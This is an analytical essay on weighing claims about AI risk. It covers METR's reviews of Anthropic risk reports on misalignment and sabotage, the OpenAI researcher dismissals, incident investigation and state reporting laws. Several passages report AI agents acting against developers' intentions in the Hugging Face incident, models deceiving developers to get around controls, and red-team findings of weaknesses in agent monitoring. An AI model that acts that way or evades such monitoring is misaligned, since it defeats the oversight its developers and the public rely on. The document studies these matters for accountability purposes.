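Goldman warned that the number of people who agree with a claim can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. In the hospital example, a second security company with the same bias would raise the reader's belief from 27 to 36 percent if it had investigated separately, but would leave it at 27 if it had only read the first company's press release. The newsletters and trade articles that repeated the MIT figure likewise added no evidence for it.

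The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence. An outsider who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. But a track record is only evidence about similar questions. Kevin Beaumont was right about the MIT paper but too dismissive of automated attacks, and good forecasts of AI revenue do not show whether anyone can control the technology.

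### When to act

How much evidence a decision needs depends on what the action costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if the danger is real. The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability of the danger multiplied by L. The precaution is worth taking if this is more than C, or equivalently, if the probability is more than C/L.

A hospital that uses the program in the earlier example would lose $1 million if the alarm is true. Changing its passwords and limiting access would cost $20,000. If these steps prevented the whole loss, they would be worth taking as long as the alarm had more than a 2 percent chance of being true, so the security company's alarm easily justifies them despite its self-interest. Shutting down the network for a month would cost $600,000, so it would be worth doing only if that chance were above 60 percent. The alarm alone does not justify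 a shutdown, but an admission from the program's maker would.

The comparison changes if the hospital can do both. Suppose the cheap step averts $800,000 of the loss. The shutdown could then avert only the remaining $200,000 and would cost three times that, so even certainty would not justify it. A drastic measure therefore has to be worth its cost compared with the best mild one, not just with doing nothing.

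The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic fails this comparison on the public evidence. Choosing another supplier for certain jobs would have dealt with most of the risk that Claude might refuse a task, and would have done far less harm. By contrast, the British cybersecurity centre's advice to reassess defences after GPT-6.2 Astra's test result took little effort to follow and was sensible even if real attackers were some way behind. The rule is also a reply to the cigarette makers' demand for proof, because insisting on certainty before taking any precaution makes sense only if the precaution would do as much harm as it might prevent.

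The rule is hard to apply to extinction, because the loss is so large that C/L is close to zero. Almost any precaution then seems justified, and a speaker can win the argument by describing a worse disaster instead of giving evidence that it is likely. But L counts only the loss that the measure would avert, which is zero if the measure would not make the disaster less likely. Some measures, such as emergency powers that outlast the emergency, could also cause great harm, which belongs in C.

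### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Readers would have to guess at motives less often if someone with nothing to gain could see the evidence. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

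In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

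A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out most of this. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, the reassurance will not last as they improve. Only someone with access to the private report could have told the public that the omitted examples made the monitoring look worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions. But a company with a veto can block the harshest reviews, and readers would not know how many it had blocked.

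METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models of the time was low. In May of the following year, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

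In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement, by the same reasoning that applies to admissions.

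### Access, secrecy and independence

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Milgrom and Roberts's result would make Hugging Face an interesting choice, because its business depends on open models and it would gain from finding faults in a closed one.

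METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. They still have to rely on METR's interpretation of that material, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

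Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself and not for METR. She considers companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own opinions. Publication would also reveal which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

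*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. It quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Staffing may be the easier problem to fix, because a month before the essay METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. The objection about authority still stands, because money does not give METR legal powers.

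Evaluators also gain when people believe evaluation is necessary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a model's release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, since one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo also wrote that it had taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator.

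### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely heavily on what a company's staff tell them, so three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 mattered outside the company too. OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

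The three disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

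Neither account is strong evidence. OpenAI would deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated, and people fired for a breach of trust have good reason to offer a more honourable explanation. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing safety work. The messages and the policy would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI had not published them.

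Whoever is right, other staff may be affected. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, a review that finds no complaints is weaker evidence that there were none. METR still published outside work done at OpenAI. Its 22 October report described a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The pair may have finished the work before the dismissals.

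### Investigating causes

A week after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan. Companies would log every case of an agent seriously violating its developer's intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions.

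Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

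METR and Redwood got much less access at OpenAI than METR's list of requirements calls for, and they could not run the prototype that did most of the damage. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR also suggested narrower early reports giving the public the basic facts. METR could benefit from its own proposal, since it would be a natural candidate to do the work, but the list is useful whoever does it.

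Investigation can make an incident look better or worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that when researchers have examined worrying behaviour closely, they have mostly found benign explanations. But Anthropic's experiments on its own test incidents found recklessness where the company had first seen an honest mistake. An observer who sees only the bad action cannot tell whether its explanation is benign.

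### Reporting and audit laws

Voluntary investigations depend on a company's goodwill. Three American states have passed laws that do not:

| State | In force | Incident reports | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Published safety frameworks, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
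| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises all three laws. Illinois is the first state to require the audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California's law also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that risks a penalty for lying is less likely to say something false, so its reassurance is stronger evidence than the same reassurance would be without the penalty.

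California's reporting duty is narrow. For the most part, it applies only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. It also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require a report. The reports may help regulators, but the state keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so readers cannot compare a company's press release with what it told the state.

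The 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has none to report. Audits could help by checking whether a company keeps and reads its logs. But auditors need a standard to check against, and Cotra's objection applies here because people have not yet agreed on what adequate control of such models looks like. Until they do, an audit can confirm that a company followed its own rules, but not that those rules are good enough.

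California's whistleblower law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so it might not have protected the OpenAI researchers even if their account is correct.

The state laws may also change. According to Mowshowitz, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei nonetheless cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 as one of the costly things the company had done for safety.

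### Questions to ask about an incident claim

- Is the claim about what happened, how serious it was, what caused it or what to do next, and does the evidence concern that same point?
- How likely is it that the speaker would have said this if it were false?
- Which parts of the statement hurt the speaker, and which parts flatter it?
- Did the speaker have the records and search them, or is it reporting only what it happened to notice?
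- Does anyone with opposing interests hold evidence of their own?
- Are the people who agree relying on separate evidence or repeating the same source?
- If an outsider reviewed the claim, what could they see, and who could change or block what they published?
- What would acting on the claim cost if it turned out to be false, and would a cheaper step avert most of the loss?
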